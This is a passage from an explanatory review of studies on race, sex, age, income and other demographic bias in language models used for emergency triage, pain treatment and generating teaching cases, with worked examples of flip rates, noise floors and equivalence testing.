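| Model | Flip rate | Flips against women for each flip against men | Excess against women, per 100 pairs | Flip rate with name, age and sex removed |
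|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 | 63.5% |

A model's flip rate doesn't show how much it favors men or women. Nvidia's Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate, but its flips went in both directions almost equally, with a slight disadvantage for men. DeepSeek flipped about a quarter as often but disadvantaged women more than any other model did. The small imbalances for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral could be due to chance.

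A high flip rate is weak evidence by itself, as the last column shows. After Young and Matthews removed the name, age and sex, the two versions of a case were practically identical, but Nemotron still gave different answers to 63.5% of the pairs. Most of its flips probably have nothing to do with sex, and a tester would need its noise floor to know how many do. DeepSeek's flip rate also stayed the same without these details, but its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00, so the disadvantage for women depended on those details.

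Women's disadvantage was largest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 chest-pain pairs and the man less urgent in 10. For Gemini the ratio was nearly five to one. This gap is troubling because, according to long-standing evidence cited by Young and Matthews, women with heart attacks and related conditions wait longer for evaluation and are investigated less thoroughly than men.

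Comparing group averages would have missed the problem. The shares of women and men that DeepSeek rated at level 1 or 2 differed by only 2.4 percentage points, within the 5-point limit that Young and Matthews had set in advance. Among patients DeepSeek rated at the same level, women and men had also been admitted to hospital at nearly equal rates.

### Harm and correctness

Even a flip rate with a known direction doesn't measure how much harm a model would do. It counts a change from level 4 to level 5, which might mean a longer wait with a sprained finger, the same as a change from level 2 to level 3, which could delay treatment for a heart attack. Young and Matthews did not link the flips to what later happened to patients, and they describe the flips as disagreements between two versions of a prompt, not as proven injuries. A triage nurse would also see how the patient looks, walks and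 breathes, and might overrule the model.

A flip rate also doesn't measure correctness. When a model puts the man at level 2 and the woman at level 3, either answer may be wrong. The five models chose the same level as the Boston nurses in only 35% to 44% of cases, though they were usually within one level. Gemini put 78% of the nurses' level 1 patients at level 2. A flip rate doesn't count that error when the model makes it in both versions of a case. The nurses' ratings are also an imperfect standard, since unequal treatment may have influenced them.

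### Age

Researchers have tested much less for age bias. Omar and colleagues, like Young and Matthews, kept age the same across versions of a case. This is sensible when age can change the right advice, but it means their main results can't show whether a model dismisses an older patient's symptoms. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, a study of nursing care plans written by language models, notes that nurses may stereotype older patients as "fragile". A model could learn the same stereotype.

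Young and Matthews sorted their pairs by age, which shows how the effect of sex varies with age. For Gemini, the ratio of flips against women to flips against men was 0.91 among patients aged 18 to 44, 1.66 among those aged 45 to 64 and 2.13 among those over 64. GPT-4.1-Nano's ratio rose similarly with age, while DeepSeek's peaked in middle age at 2.90. A study that Young and Matthews cite found the opposite pattern in human care. Women under 50 in hospital with a heart attack died at more than twice the rate of men of the same age, and the gap disappeared by about age 75.

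A direct test of age bias would need cases where physicians agree beforehand that a 40-year-old and a 75-year-old should get the same advice, such as a clean cut that needs stitches. Levy and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-3.5's sexual-health answers suited 25-year-olds far better than 70-year-olds suggests that such a test would be worth running.

### Sex and race combined

A test that varies only the patient's sex can miss a bias that affects only Black women, for example. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) therefore combined two sexes with six racial categories. They gave seven models the records of about 200 emergency patients, each in 12 versions, and compared the average severity levels the models assigned, where lower numbers mean higher priority.

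The widest gap was in GPT-4o mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, a difference of two thirds of a level for the same symptoms. Race had a significant effect in five of the seven models. Sex had a significant effect in three, GPT-4o mini and two Claude 3 models, all of which gave women higher priority than men. *EQUITRIAGE* found the reverse for DeepSeek and Gemini. The two studies tested different models, so both may be right, but neither supports a general claim that language models under-triage women.

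Lee and colleagues overstate their results in two places. They write that every model showed significant bias, but they found no significant differences for Gemini 2.0 Flash or OpenAI's o3-mini. They also write that white men were consistently the least preferred group, but white men came last in only three models, once in a tie with Asian men.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of an effect. Llama 3.1 had a highly significant race effect, yet its averages for all 12 profiles lay between 2.46 and 2.52. If the assigned levels differ mostly by one step, about one patient in 17 would change level between the profiles with the lowest and highest averages. That is still a fair number of people in a busy hospital, but a much smaller problem than the gap in GPT-4o mini.

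Lee and colleagues assumed that sex and race should never change a triage level. They acknowledge that sex can sometimes justify a different decision, but defend the assumption by noting that the triage guidelines have no separate rules for men and women. The assumption is easier to accept for race than for sex.

### Income, housing and language in children's triage

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten open-weight models on 352 real visits to children's emergency departments. They added a single line of context to each visit, such as the family's housing or insurance, and checked whether the model assigned a different severity level than it did without that line. They instructed the models in the prompt to ignore this kind of information. Nine of the models gave stable enough answers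 on repeated runs to include in the analysis.

The results for the original Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, show how much a single flip rate can conceal:

| Line added to the case | Child became less urgent | Child became more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Housing instability or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% |
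| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |

"Stable housing" and "homelessness" changed almost the same share of answers, but in opposite directions. Signs of comfort tended to lower the urgency assigned to a child, and signs of hardship tended to raise it. Racial labels differed less from each other. Answers changed for 15.9% of white children and 19.0% of Black children, with urgency rising in some cases and falling in others.

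Some of these changes are reasonable. If a parent needs an interpreter, the nurse may have an incomplete history, and caution makes sense until someone completes it. The same model raised a third of children to a more urgent level when the added line mentioned concerns about safety at home, and many clinicians would agree with that decision. Aljohani and colleagues call every change "counterfactual sensitivity" and reserve "potential bias" for changes without a clinical reason. Secure housing, for example, is not a clinical reason to make a child wait longer with the same breathing trouble.

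Larger models and models with medical training were not reliably fairer. MedGemma-27B-IT, a medical model from Google, changed about 41% of its answers when the added line concerned demographics or living conditions. In roughly 30% of cases the change was more than one full level. The most stable model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Aljohani and colleagues had trained further on triage cases. It changed 5.3% of its answers across all types of added context, compared with 16.0% for the original. To check that this version had not simply learned to ignore the extra line, the researchers added that the child was having a seizure, and it raised the urgency in every case.

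### Dizziness and exam questions

A study of dizziness by some of the same researchers makes the mental-health findings look less settled. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 100 invented cases, each in one neutral version and 33 with different patient descriptions. Each model answered five yes-or-no questions about every version ten times, for a total of 2,040,000 answers. The repeated runs improve on the preprint by Omar and colleagues, who ran each prompt only once.

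This time the models recommended mental-health referral 7.7 percentage points less often for homeless patients than in the neutral version. The reduction was 9.1 points for Black homeless patients and 12.2 points for Black transgender women. The models recommended brain imaging 4.0 points more often for low-income patients, who had got fewer scans in the earlier study.

One possible explanation is that anxiety can cause dizziness, so the neutral patient may already have had a reasonable chance of referral, which a label could then lower. The same label can make the same kind of recommendation more likely in one set of cases and less likely in another, so neither study supports the broad conclusion that models over-refer homeless patients for psychiatric care. The differences shrank when the cases contained clearer diagnostic information, so labels probably have the most influence in ambiguous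 cases.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 medical exam questions, first as written and then with an opening phrase that stated the patient's race and sex. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

That number can't be used to measure racial or sexual bias. The opening phrase also gave an age, and the program used 45 whenever it found no age in the position it expected. One prompt began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". Another added a 45-year-old patient to a question about the statistics of a cancer study. The medical models also ran at a setting that makes answers vary by chance, so some answers would have changed even without a new phrase. The overall rate also doesn't match the rates for the individual models. Each model had the same number of comparisons, so the overall rate should equal the average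 of the six models' rates, but those range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%.

Purkayastha and colleagues also counted 3,128 signs of stereotyping in the models' explanations. They used GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, to identify all of these signs, and no clinician checked the results. The researchers reasonably describe the work as a stress test for finding cases that need closer review.

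### How the bias arises

The most common explanation is that models learn from records of unequal care. If notes about homeless patients often mention a psychiatric assessment, then "psychiatric assessment" becomes a likely continuation of a note about a homeless patient, even one who came in with a cough. Omar and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians send homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients for such assessments disproportionately often. DeepSeek's handling of women with chest pain fits this explanation.

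Other results do not fit the idea that models merely copy human patterns. Young and Matthews cite research that found Black patients in American emergency departments received less urgent ratings and waited longer than comparable white patients. The models in the preprint instead rated Black patients slightly more urgent. Gemini's gap between men and women was also widest at the ages where the human gap is narrowest.

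Tuning on human feedback may account for some of these reversals. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training could have produced a preference for certain groups as a side effect. If raters reward answers that show concern for disadvantaged people, a model may learn to respond more cautiously to the identity word itself. GPT-4o's explanations are consistent with this. Omar and colleagues questioned it about 40 cases in which it had recommended a mental-health assessment only after they added an identity label. In 30 of them, its explanation explicitly cited the patient's identity, often arguing that such groups are vulnerable and that medicine overlooks their needs. It withdrew 20 of those 30 recommendations when challenged.

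This evidence is suggestive at best. A model's explanation of its own answer may not describe what produced it, and a model may agree with a challenge simply because it was challenged. A better test would compare the same model before and after tuning. Aljohani and colleagues included one such pair, two versions of a small MedGemma model, but had to drop the version without the tuning because its answers matched across all five repeated runs in under 4% of cases.

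Bias can also come from indirect cues when the prompt contains no identity words. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 details about a patient, each in a positive and a negative wording. Young and Matthews cite it as evidence that such details can bias a triage decision even after explicit labels are removed.

A patient's writing style can have a similar effect. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts. They added typos and extra spaces, removed references to gender, and made the wording more uncertain, dramatic or informal. MIT News reports that changes in style and grammar made the models more likely to advise patients to manage their condition themselves. Messages from frightened people are usually less tidy than medical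 exam questions. In MIT IMES's *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, Gourabathina points out that developers often train and test models on such exam questions, then use the models for quite different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is.

Typos are more common among people who are writing in a second language or had little schooling. A model that treats messages with typos as less serious will disadvantage these groups even if it has no information about who they are. This error is also more dangerous than most of those in the study by Omar and colleagues, where labels tended to bring patients more care than they needed, because someone who reports a serious symptom in a poorly typed message may be advised to stay at home.

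## Telling demographic bias from random variation

Some answers that change in a counterfactual test would have changed even if the tester had kept the patient's identity the same. Before attributing a changed answer to race or sex, a tester needs to know how often the answer changes when the patient's identity does not.

### Why an identical prompt gets different answers

A chatbot usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. The model computes a score z for every possible token, and the software that runs it turns the scores into probabilities:

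p(token) = e^(z/T) / Σ e^(z/T).

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose a triage question has two plausible answers, "immediately" with a score of 2.4 and "today" with a score of 2.0. The chatbot answers "immediately" about 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 69% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, that share approaches 100%.

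Even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee the same answer every time. Commercial servers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can affect the order in which a processor adds up long lists of numbers. The processor rounds after each addition, so a different order can produce slightly different token scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer can change too because each token depends on the ones before it.

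Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often models changed their decisions across repeated runs at a temperature of 0. Of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer, three made the same decisions every time, and the fourth gave different ones in 2.7% of comparisons. A fifth model, accessed through a commercial service, changed its decision in 2.3% of comparisons.

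### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the share of answers that change when a tester runs the identical prompt again. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured it for clinical agents, which are LLMs that work through a series of steps. Each agent triaged an invented patient, ordered tests, read the results, decided on admission, prescribed drugs and documented the visit. They ran 16 vignettes ten times each and compared all 45 pairs of runs per vignette on six yes-or-no decisions, which made 4,320 comparisons. The main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, made different decisions in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

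The floor depended heavily on the decision. The decision on whether to transfer a patient to intensive care changed in 2.2% of comparisons, and the decision on whether to advise caution with controlled substances changed in 17.9%. The researchers gave no criteria for the second decision, so a vague question may account for some of that variation. The floor also ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. The two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range, so a tester can't guess a model's floor from its size.

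Comparing a flip rate with the noise floor is harder than it looks. If a model recommends an action for a patient with probability p, two runs will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If it recommends the action for the other version of the patient with probability q, then

expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (p − q)².

Suppose a chatbot recommends admission in 80% of runs for a man and 70% for an otherwise identical woman. The noise floor, which is how often two runs of the same version are expected to disagree, is 32% for the man and 42% for the woman, an average of 37%. The expected flip rate between the two versions is 38%, so the gap of ten percentage points adds only one point. A tester who measured the noise floor on the woman's version alone would find a flip rate below it. A flip rate within the noise floor therefore does not prove that a model is fair.

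The direction of the flips is more informative. In the same example, the chatbot admits only the man in 24% of pairs and only the woman in 14%. Over 200 vignettes, that would mean 48 flips against the woman and 28 against the man. If sex made no difference, an imbalance at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. This comparison is McNemar's test.

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend measuring the noise floor separately for each decision, on both versions of the patient, and at the settings the real system uses. Testing at a temperature of 0 can mislead because the model then always picks the likelier answer. If a patient's name lowers the probability of admission from 51% to 49%, the decision will flip every time at that setting, whereas a chatbot that samples answers according to their probabilities will behave almost as before.

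### Unequal pain treatment by people

Pain is a good test case because it can't be measured objectively and researchers have documented unequal treatment for decades. *The neurobiology of social stress resulting from Racism* describes a study of emergency patients with broken limbs, in which Black patients were less likely than white patients to get pain medication despite reporting similar pain. CAPC's *Racial variation in pain medication prescriptions* (2026) summarises a study of more than 100,000 American cancer patients that found racial differences in strong-opioid prescribing for breast and prostate cancer but not for pancreatic cancer.

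In a 2016 experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, 222 white medical students and residents rated the pain of one Black and one white patient and judged 15 statements about racial biology, 11 of them false. About half held false beliefs. *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences* (Lujan and DiCarlo, 2024) reports that 40% of first- and second-year students thought Black people have thicker skin. *Treatment Disparities Among the Black Population* reports that trainees with such beliefs rated the Black patient's pain lower and recommended worse treatment. The others rated the Black patient's pain higher and showed no bias in their treatment recommendations.

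Deb and Rodman repeated this experiment with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, giving the models each trainee's age, sex and year of training. Gemini endorsed 24% of the false statements, GPT-4 9% and the trainees 12%. Pain ratings did not differ significantly by the patient's race. When the researchers analysed models and trainees together, false beliefs were associated with lower pain ratings for Black patients. This is weak evidence about the models, because the trainees contributed to the result and the estimate was very imprecise.

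### Early null results for GPT-4

Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2023), in *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, tested GPT-4 in March 2023 on 45 vignettes, adding a sentence that gave the patient's race. GPT-4 diagnosed every patient correctly in all four racial versions. It chose the correct triage level in 30 of the 45 vignettes when the patient was white or Asian, and in 28 when the patient was Black or Hispanic. Ito and colleagues concluded that racial bias was probably absent or relatively small.

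Their test could easily have missed a moderate bias. When they ran the original vignettes three times, the triage level stayed the same in only 36 of 45 cases. GPT-4 recognised 11 of 15 emergencies in Black patients and all 15 in Hispanic patients. With only 15 cases, that gap could be chance, though it would be alarming in a larger study. The diagnoses were too easy to reveal much, since GPT-4 got 44 of 45 right when the vignettes didn't mention race.

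Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024), a group led by a different Young, took 40 real cases in *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations* and wrote each in 12 versions, one for each combination of six racial groups and two sexes. Neither race nor sex affected the pain ratings or opioid recommendations of GPT-4 or Gemini, although Gemini recommended strong opioids more often than GPT-4 did. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* presents this as a sign that such models could reduce bias in prescribing. The study did not test whether doctors who saw the advice treated patients more equally, and it did not measure a noise floor.

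### The pain audit of November 2026

Young and Matthews (2026) ran a much larger test in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They first tested four open-weight models on six acute-pain cases. They then extended the audit to 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and added 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public collection by a clinical expert. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as with or without reasoning (working through intermediate steps before answering). The 24 configurations, which include the first four models, produced 58,080 responses in all.

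Each case had eight versions, for Black, white, Hispanic and Asian men and women. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex. Others gave only a name, although pronouns revealed the patient's sex in the Q-Pain cases. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and made a decision about opioids. Young and Matthews compared each patient with a white man who had the same condition.

In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own rating, such as 9 out of 10, and the four models returned that number in 61% to 100% of responses. This could have produced a false null result, so Young and Matthews replaced the rating with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room or guarding an injured leg.

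The audit made 1,386 comparisons between patients. In 25 of them the p-value was below 0.05, but some such results are expected by chance in a study this large. None of the 25 remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false positives.

The researchers applied a less strict correction within each configuration, which left six significant differences. All six favoured Black patients, who received either higher pain ratings or more opioid offers than the white man. The largest gap in offers was in DeepSeek with reasoning, which offered Black men an opioid 10.3 percentage points more often. The differences in pain ratings were all below a fifth of a point. All six differences appeared when the prompt stated the patient's race. Young and Matthews suggest that tuning may have taught models to respond carefully to racial labels, but they did not test this.

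### One comparison worked through

Young and Matthews tested Ministral-3, a small model from the French company Mistral, on pairs of prompts, one with a white man's name and one with a name from another group. Its decision on whether to recommend a strong opioid differed in 18.9% of these pairs, but it also differed in 16.0% of pairs with an identical prompt. About 16 of every 19 changed decisions would therefore probably have occurred without a new name, so the 18.9% figure overstates bias unless it is compared with this noise floor.

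The remaining 2.9 percentage points could be chance, since the data came from only six cases, but they could also reflect a sizeable effect. By the formula above, they correspond to a typical shift of about 17 percentage points in the probability of prescribing a strong opioid (0.17² ≈ 0.029). The average difference for any group was at most 6.7 points, and none was significant. If the larger shifts are real, they must raise prescribing in some cases and lower it in others.

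Both percentages come from runs with different seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices a model makes, so two runs with the same seed share much of their randomness. When both patients had the same seed, only 8.6% of Ministral-3's decisions differed. Comparing that figure with the 16.0% floor would make the model look more consistent between patients than between two runs for one patient, but only because the two patients shared a seed.

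### Testing for equality

A study that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one. Researchers can use equivalence testing to look for positive evidence that a model treats two groups nearly the same. They first choose a margin, the largest difference too small to matter, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Usually this means that the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely inside the margin.

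Young and Matthews set the margin at one point for pain ratings, half the change that counts as clinically important in patients with chronic pain. For opioid decisions they set it at ten percentage points. All 574 differences in pain ratings passed. For opioids, the six original cases settled little, because the intervals for the first four models stretched as far as 25 points below zero and 20 points above it. The 50 Q-Pain cases were more informative:

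| Outcome | Wider margin | Differences that passed | Narrower margin | Differences that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 1 point | 238 of 238 | 0.25 points | 237 of 238 |
| Opioid offered | 10 percentage points | 229 of 238 | 5 percentage points | 170 of 238 |
| High dose | 10 percentage points | 222 of 238 | 5 percentage points | 118 of 238 |

The audit therefore shows that the models rated pain almost equally, but for many opioid decisions it only failed to detect a difference. The ten-point margin is also wide. In an emergency-department study that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, and a model with a gap almost that large could fall within the margin.

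Equal pain ratings are also limited evidence that a model is unbiased, because the ratings depended almost entirely on the medical case. Llama 3.2 gave every patient the same rating within each of the six original cases. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered the Q-Pain cases also offered opioids to at least 95% of white men, so they could offer them only slightly more often to any other group.

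### How one name could have produced a false finding

Young and Matthews used names because clinical notes often reveal identity that way, and because a model that responds carefully to the word "Black" might not do so with a name. No model showed the pattern they expected, which was lower pain ratings and fewer strong opioids for patients with Black or Hispanic names.

Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. The researchers gave each group two names, and nearly all of the gap came from one of the white men's names, Greg Baker. Gemma gave Baker an average rating of 7.67, the lowest of all 16 names, and gave the other white man, Todd Walsh, a typical 7.77. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Walsh's. A tester who used only Greg Baker to represent white men would have reported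 a difference by race and sex that Walsh's ratings hardly support.

The gap between Baker and Walsh may be due to chance, since Young and Matthews did not test it formally. Using several names per group makes it easier to distinguish the effect of one name from a difference between groups, and they used ten for the Q-Pain cases.

### Differences between models

The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's identity. For the same white men in the Q-Pain cases, Gemma 3 recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of responses and Llama 3.2 in 93%. Settings also mattered. Turning on reasoning made DeepSeek offer opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. A copy of Gemma 3 on a commercial service recommended the high dose about 24 points more often than a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer, although the two copies also ran on different software.

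A hospital therefore can't rely on an audit of a different configuration, even of the same model. A model can also treat groups equally and still give bad advice. Llama 3.2 treated the groups much alike, but its answer fully matched the Q-Pain expert's only 5% of the time. The expert recommended the low dose in all 50 cases, which is a crude standard, but a model that almost always chooses the high dose is hard to defend.

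### Why the audits disagree

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion about pain in *LLM-Guided Pain Management*. They gave ten models 1,000 pain vignettes, half of them about cancer. Each vignette had 33 versions with different patient descriptions and one neutral version. For non-cancer pain, the models recommended opioids for 37.7% of patients in the neutral version, 41.0% of Black homeless patients and 35.7% of middle-income patients. For cancer pain, the figures were 79.5% in the neutral version and 84.8% for Black homeless patients.

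Much of the disagreement probably comes from which attributes each team tested. Young and Matthews varied only race and sex, while the largest effects in the other study involved homelessness. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* also found higher odds of a mental-health referral for homeless, low-income, unemployed and some transgender patients. This explanation is only partial, since Young and Matthews did find that sex affected triage.

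The two pain audits also contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. With 3.4 million answers, Omar and colleagues could detect a gap of about three percentage points. In most configurations, the smallest gap in opioid offers that Young and Matthews could reliably detect was between 3 and 9 points, even before they corrected for multiple comparisons, so they could easily have missed an effect of the size that Omar and colleagues found. Neither audit found that models gave Black patients less pain relief, as human clinicians do.

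Random variation is unlikely to explain the positive findings of Omar and colleagues. It changes individual answers, but over hundreds of cases, changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. It is a bigger problem for studies that report only a flip rate, such as the exam-question study by Purkayastha and colleagues.

Whether a study finds bias also depends on which outcomes it measures. Omar and colleagues found almost identical pain scores across groups, but their vignettes included the patient's own rating, which the models may have copied. A study that measured only pain scores would have found no bias in the same models. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, a 2026 audit that used dental X-rays, found that adding demographic details never changed GPT-5.4's advice on pain management but changed its stated confidence in 45.6%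 of comparisons.

Newer models may be fairer when making decisions about pain treatment. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated racial and gender groups differently on the Q-Pain cases, and the recent models mostly did not. But in emergency cases, Omar and colleagues found that GPT-5 varied its decisions by patient group at least as much as GPT-4o did, and more on several measures.

Young and Matthews also required short, structured answers, which might suppress a bias that would appear in free text. But the answer format can't easily explain their disagreement with Omar and colleagues, who also asked for scores and fixed categories. Free text is harder to test because it needs a grader. *Statistically Significant Results on Biases and Errors of LLMs* used language models as graders and found significant race and gender differences only for particular combinations of answering model and grading model. A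 tester with a single grader could therefore have reported a bias that another grader would not have found.

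## Demographic bias in how patients are imagined and described

The tests of triage and pain treatment compared a model's recommendations for patients it was given. A model can also be biased in how it imagines or describes patients. It may supply a race or sex when the prompt gives none, or describe two similar people in different words. These biases can lead to worse care when someone relies on what the model writes. A medical student who learns from generated cases in which nearly every heart patient is a man may be slow to suspect a heart attack in a woman. A care manager who reads a summary that omits a woman's chest infection may arrange less help for her. The model may also draw on the same associations when it ranks possible diagnoses for a real patient.

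### Cases generated by GPT-4

In the best-known early test, *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to write short cases for 18 diseases and to include each patient's demographic details. They ran ten versions of the prompt 100 times each and compared the resulting 1,000 cases per disease with American statistics.

For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 966 of the 1,000 patients GPT-4 described were Black, including 810 Black women. Both groups have a higher risk of the disease, but GPT-4 exaggerated the difference. Women made up 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis patients and 96% of the multiple sclerosis patients whose sex GPT-4 specified. GPT-4 generally underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients, but overrepresented them in cases of hepatitis B and tuberculosis. For diseases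 that affect the sexes about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, it wrote mostly about men.

Instructions did little to correct this. Asking GPT-4 to consider how common the disease was in each group barely changed the shares. When asked to avoid bias, it made women and Black patients too common across all the diseases.

### The repeat with reasoning models

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and the full version of DeepSeek-R1. They used the same 18 diseases, specified an American population and generated 36,000 cases. For each group and disease they calculated

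misrepresentation = share of generated patients − share of real patients.

If 60% of generated HIV patients were Black, compared with 40% of real ones, the misrepresentation would be +20 percentage points. The researchers counted a gap of more than 20 points in either direction as significant.

| | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients, median misrepresentation | +44 | +31 |
| White patients | −8.2 | −21 |
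| Hispanic patients | −14 | −8.8 |
| Asian patients | −4.6 | −4.4 |
| Women | −27 | −23 |
| Diseases with a gap above 20 points for at least one race | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Diseases with a gap above 20 points for sex | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Misrepresentation varied widely around the medians, depending on the disease. For DeepSeek-R1, it ranged from −21 to +81 points for Black patients and from −35 to +47 for Asian patients. The racial shares differed from the real ones by a statistically significant amount for all 18 diseases, but with 1,000 cases per disease even a fairly small gap would be significant, so the 20-point count is more informative.

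GPT-4 overrepresented Black patients by a median of 15 points and passed the 20-point threshold for race in 12 diseases. The reasoning models were therefore no better and possibly worse. The comparison is approximate because Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier paper rather than rerunning the model. Both reasoning models date from January 2025, so current models may do better or worse.

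DeepSeek-R1 writes out its intermediate reasoning, and Docking and colleagues read 20 of these traces. When the model chose a patient's race or sex, its reasoning included associations, such as a disease being "more prevalent in" some group, but no figures. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning may strengthen stereotypes by bringing them up explicitly, though 20 traces are too few to establish this.

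More capable models do not necessarily have weaker stereotypes. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* used a word-association test on medical topics, in which zero means no stereotyping. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.45 and DeepSeek-Chat 0.47, while the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22. Its lower score may only mean that it had learned fewer associations of any kind.

### Women with heart attacks

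*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on 15 heart and blood-vessel conditions. Of the 1,000 heart attack patients GPT-4o generated, 927 were men. Men make up about 61% of real heart attack patients in the United States, so the misrepresentation of men is about +32 points. A student who read 50 of these cases would see about four women, compared with about 20 in a representative set.

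The sampling temperature explains little of this gap. At temperature T, the odds between two options are their odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. Real heart attack patients include 61 men for every 39 women, or odds of 1.56. Krieger and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which would raise those odds to 1.56^(1/0.7), or about 1.9, equivalent to 65% men. A model whose probabilities matched the real shares would have produced about 650 men, not 927.

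GPT-4o was still an improvement on GPT-4 overall. GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 points. GPT-4o did so in 11, by an average of 19 points, and overrepresented women in the other four.

### Whether generated cases should match the population

A teacher who asks for one case of sarcoidosis may want a typical patient, and in the United States a Black woman is a reasonable choice. Docking and colleagues acknowledge that models may produce typical cases by default. As in the earlier study, they requested one case at a time, so the model had no record of the cases it had already written. If it chose a typical patient each time, the 1,000 cases together would be badly skewed, even though each was defensible by itself.

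Another teacher may want more variety than the population has. A set of heart attack cases with equal numbers of men and women would underrepresent men by 11 points, yet it might prepare students better than a set that matched the population exactly. Misrepresentation therefore measures distance from the population, and whether that distance is a fault depends on what the cases are for.

Neither defence covers all of the results. About half of American heart failure patients are men, so neither sex is more typical, but 901 of GPT-4's 1,000 heart failure patients were men. For high blood pressure the figure was 878, though only about 49% of real patients are men. A set that is 90% male also gives students little variety. Other uses require realistic proportions. For example, Zack and colleagues warn that developers might train new models on generated cases.

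Describing the most typical patient is defensible when a teacher needs one exam question, but not when a teacher builds a whole course from separate requests. A fairer test for that second use would ask for a full set of cases in one prompt. Docking and colleagues similarly suggest showing the model its previous cases so that it can vary the next one.

### From the picture to the diagnosis

Zack and colleagues tested whether demographic bias affects GPT-4's diagnoses, using 19 teaching cases chosen so that race and sex should not change the list of likely diagnoses. Changing the patient's race or sex significantly altered the rank of the correct diagnosis in seven cases. In one, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever). GPT-4 ranked mononucleosis first for every white patient, but for only 42 of 50 Black men, 32 of 50 Hispanic men and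 32 of 50 Asian men. For the remaining men, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first.

That result fits a racial stereotype, but GPT-4 did not do consistently worse for any group across the 19 cases. It also did not consistently favour the correct disease in groups where that disease is more common, as it would have if it had simply applied its exaggerated base rates.

Krieger and colleagues tested both pictures and diagnoses in GPT-4o. For the diagnoses, they took 50 real hospital notes about heart and blood-vessel disease, made a male and a female version of each, and asked the model 100 times per version for the ten most likely diagnoses. The rank of the correct diagnosis differed significantly between the two versions in 11 notes, and in eight of these it was lower for the woman. The largest gap was for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, which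 had an average rank of 9.1 for the woman and 6.2 for the man.

Two of the eight notes were about heart attacks. In one, the correct diagnosis ranked 2.75 on average for the woman and 2.02 for the man. In the other, it ranked 10.9 for the woman and 10.5 for the man, which suggests that GPT-4o nearly always left it off the list for both. The diagnosis ranked closer to the top for the man in both notes, which is consistent with the generated cases, but the gaps are much smaller than one would expect from a model that made 93% of its generated heart attack patients male.

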